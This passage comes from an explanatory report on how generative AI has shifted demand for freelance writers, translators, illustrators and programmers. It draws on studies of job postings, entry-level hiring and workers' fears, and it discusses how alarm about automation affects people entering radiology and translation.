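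This sorting distinguishes helping a worker from replacing one, which the 2023 exposure ratings do not. Of the 116 groups, 12 were substitutable, mostly in writing and translation, and 59 were complementary, many of them in programming.

All three categories followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Afterwards, postings for unaffected skills rose by 17%, and postings for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to them. In absolute terms, demand for substitutable skills therefore fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). The paper's figure of 7% comes from subtracting 17 from 24. Demand for complementary skills hardly changed overall, but individual skills within the category moved in very different directions.

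| Skill | Category | Change after ChatGPT, relative to unaffected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "about us" pages | Substitutable | −59% |
| Writing about property | Substitutable | −52% |
| Translating Western European languages | Substitutable | −23% |
| Writing for blogs | Substitutable | −20% |
| Machine learning | Complementary | +24% or +29% (the paper gives both) |
| Building AI chatbots | Complementary | +179% |

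With 71 estimates, the most extreme are probably partly due to chance, and Teutloff and colleagues advise caution with the figures for single skills. The ranking of skills is still believable, because language models work better in French and German than in Arabic or Hebrew, and demand fell more for translation between Western European languages.

Nearly all of the clear loss came from jobs expected to last three weeks or less, where postings for substitutable skills fell 25% behind. A chatbot can write a shop owner a page about her business in a minute, but a client commissioning six months of writing also needs someone to plan it, keep track of what has already been published and take responsibility for the result.

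#### Beginners and the best freelancers

Clients on the marketplace can say whether they want a cheap beginner or someone more experienced. Postings for beginners rose by about 34% in unaffected skills, and the paper's estimates imply that they rose by about 14% in complementary skills. That left beginners' postings in complementary skills 15% lower than if they had kept pace with those in unaffected skills. Teutloff and colleagues describe this gap as falling demand for novices, but beginners missed out on much of the growth rather than losing existing work.

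Experience does not seem to have protected freelancers whose skills AI could replace, since demand fell about as much for experienced freelancers as for others. Hui and colleagues found that even high-quality freelancers lost work and earnings, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that the top-rated lost the most. A chatbot may narrow the gap between an average writer and a good one, giving clients less reason to pay for a good one.

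AI's effect on freelancers also varies by trade. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while technical workers gained.

But researchers disagree about programming. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, Demirci and colleagues examined 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped coding with writing as automatable work, and found that listings for such work fell by 21% compared with work that depends more on manual effort. Teutloff and colleagues put most coding in the complementary category, where demand held up. The disagreement is partly about which coding jobs a client can do without a coder.

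#### Illustrators

The first version of ChatGPT could not generate images, so Teutloff and colleagues counted illustration as unaffected. But image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had come out a few months earlier. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarises the research on these tools, Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in postings for image creation, and Hui and colleagues found that freelance artists lost both jobs and earnings. If illustration was shrinking too, Teutloff and colleagues compared writers with a group that was also losing work, so the true loss to writers was probably larger than 24%.

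In the Society of Authors' survey, 26% of illustrators had lost work to AI and 37% said their earnings had fallen, according to Publishers Weekly. Both shares are lower than those for translators. Even a recognisable style gives limited protection. The children's illustrator Chris Haughton typed a request for a squirrel in his own style into Midjourney and got one. One set of training data contained the cover of his first book 88 times.

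Lysyakov and Viswanathan, cited by Teutloff and colleagues, found that when image generators arrived, the less successful designers on one crowdsourcing site left, while the more capable ones moved to complex tasks where AI was less competitive.

#### Using the tool and fearing it

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 21 who used generative AI, 13 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, compared with 3 of the 9 who didn't use it. The sample is tiny, but the difference fits the larger surveys, in which heavier users of AI are more afraid for their own jobs.

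Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer who uses AI, said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. A freelancer paid by the job gains from this speed until clients learn about it and start to pay less for each logo or make their own. Refusing to use AI would not help Rahman, because competitors who use it would be faster.

### Programmers

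US job postings for software developers peaked in 2022 and then fell steeply. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that postings for occupations exposed to automation began to fall before ChatGPT was released that November. Apart from AI, the obvious possible causes are rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Code, which can write and edit programs by itself. Surprisingly, software postings had risen by almost 15% by June 2026, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Other exposed occupations also recovered faster than unexposed ones over the past year. The recovery started from a low point, and software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

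Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", though it accepts that this doesn't prove cause. Cheaper code may have made firms want more software, as cheaper cloth once made people want curtains. Or firms may be hiring people to build AI products, in which case the jobs depend on the AI boom continuing.

#### Where the new postings are

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. The two groups overlap. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings now mention AI somewhere, but many of these must be ordinary programming jobs that involve a new tool.

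In the first quarter of 2026, only 4.5% of software postings were for entry-level jobs and 69.3% were for senior ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The entry-level share was already small in 2019, which suggests that AI is not the main reason it is low. In technology jobs, it fell by just over one percentage point between 2019 and 2025. The mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the senior share rose by 9, so on this measure people with two to four years' experience lost the most.

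Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, define junior postings differently, as those asking for three years' experience or less. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior software postings fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The decline was larger than in other computing occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering, where language models can do much less. A general slump in junior hiring is therefore a less likely explanation, though a slump specific to software would look much the same.

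Much of the change came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles. If an employer changes "three years" to "four years", the posting counts as senior instead of junior. If there are 100 of each and employers raise the requirement in eight junior postings, there are now 92 junior postings and 108 senior ones. The ratio of junior to senior postings has fallen by 15% without any employer cancelling a job. The change makes little difference to a graduate with no experience, who can't get the job under either requirement.

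The remaining junior postings listed problem solving, communication and attention to detail more often, with no increase for specialised AI skills. A graduate who takes a machine learning course after reading about the boom in AI jobs may therefore be preparing for posts that mostly go to experienced people.

Large technology companies seem to have cut junior hiring most. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimates that 12 of them have reduced hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff by about 65% since 2019, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). These firms hired unusually fast during the pandemic, so the decline reflects the end of that boom as well as the effect of AI. Payroll records also show young workers losing ground in exposed occupations.

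Pay has moved little. Wages in software postings were 2.1% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

#### Developers' own fears

In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, software developers who use AI at work were hardly more afraid of losing their jobs to it than other users, even though their occupation is highly exposed to AI. The average may combine low fear among senior developers with high fear among junior ones.

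A developer with ten years' experience may be right to think her job is safe, but a survey of workers will miss someone with the same degree and no experience who cannot get a job.

### Where alarm came early and where it came late

Radiologists have lost far fewer jobs, if any, than Hinton warned they would. He judged radiology by the task that impressed him, but radiologists also had other tasks, a legal monopoly on the final reading and a growing number of patients.

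In 2024, the alarm among freelance translators, writers and illustrators was roughly in proportion to the work they had lost. They often sell a single task by the word, page or picture. When a machine can do that task, clients stop ordering it, and freelancers have no employer to move them to other work. They also notice the loss quickly because they see their orders fall.

For translators as a group, though, the trouble began well before 2024. Their relative pay stopped rising around 2010, but their number kept growing slowly for some years afterwards. Judged only by job totals, the occupation would have looked healthy in 2015, much as handloom weaving did in 1815.

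In programming, alarm about AI came too late for new recruits. A student who started a computing degree in 2021, at the height of the boom, graduated into a job market that had already weakened. For senior developers the alarm has so far been premature, because demand for their work has recovered. The latest of these figures are from June 2026, however, and the recovery could change because the newest coding agents are much better than those of 2025.

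#### Exposed and protected people with the same job title

An occupation's name mostly describes what people produce, but their risk of losing work to automation depends more on what the client would do without them. Two translators with the same degree may therefore face different risks. A streaming service can publish slightly clumsy subtitles, but a hospital keeps paying for an interpreter it trusts because a mistranslated dose may kill someone.

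An occupation's average exposure to automation can describe nobody in it. In a hypothetical group of 100 translators, 70 write subtitles and could hand 90% of their tasks to a machine, while 30 interpret at medical meetings and could hand over 20%. The average exposure is 69%, which is too low for the subtitlers and far too high for the interpreters. A subtitler who reads about the success of medical interpreters learns little about her own prospects unless she can become one.

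The same tool may also help one person and harm another. A senior programmer who hands routine coding to an agent has more time for design, but junior programmers used to earn a wage and learn by doing that coding. A large employer can also protect people whose tasks are exposed, since it may have other work for them and a freelancer's client does not.

#### How alarm keeps people out

Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists will put medical students off the field and make the shortage of radiologists worse. Training after medical school often takes five or six years, so any students who decided against radiology in 2017 would otherwise be starting work in hospitals about now.

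Her worry is plausible, but the figures on training posts don't show whether she is right, because they count only the places hospitals offered, not the students who wanted them. Radiology is also one of the most competitive specialties. If three students want each place and one loses interest, the hospital still fills it. Alarm reduces the number of radiologists only if it leaves places empty. If a tenth of the 1,208 places stayed empty for five years, hospitals would eventually have about 600 fewer radiologists.

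Alarm about automation can also lead translation schools to close. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, home to one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced in 2025 that it would end its on-site graduate programmes by summer 2027. Many people blame AI, 樊 reports. Schools can close for other reasons too, but each closure leaves students who would still have chosen translation with one fewer place to learn it.

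*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes research showing that fewer new freelancers entered writing and coding on the freelance platform Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Clients were also posting fewer of these jobs, so people may have stayed away because there was less work rather than out of fear. It is just as hard to separate fear from falling demand among the apprentices who moved away from language-heavy occupations.

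Whether staying away is harmful depends on whether the alarm is justified. If demand for translators is falling, each student who chooses something else avoids a poor career and leaves a little more work for those already in the trade. If demand is rising, as in radiology, staying away worsens the shortage, which raises pay for the students who ignored the warning.

Employers' alarm has a different effect, because employers who expect junior jobs to disappear can make that happen by not offering any. Westby and colleagues warn that firms which hire fewer beginners now may later run short of experienced engineers. The harm to beginners may last longer than the harm to firms, as Indeed Hiring Lab notes that people who enter the labour market when hiring is weak can earn less for up to a decade, even if the economy recovers.
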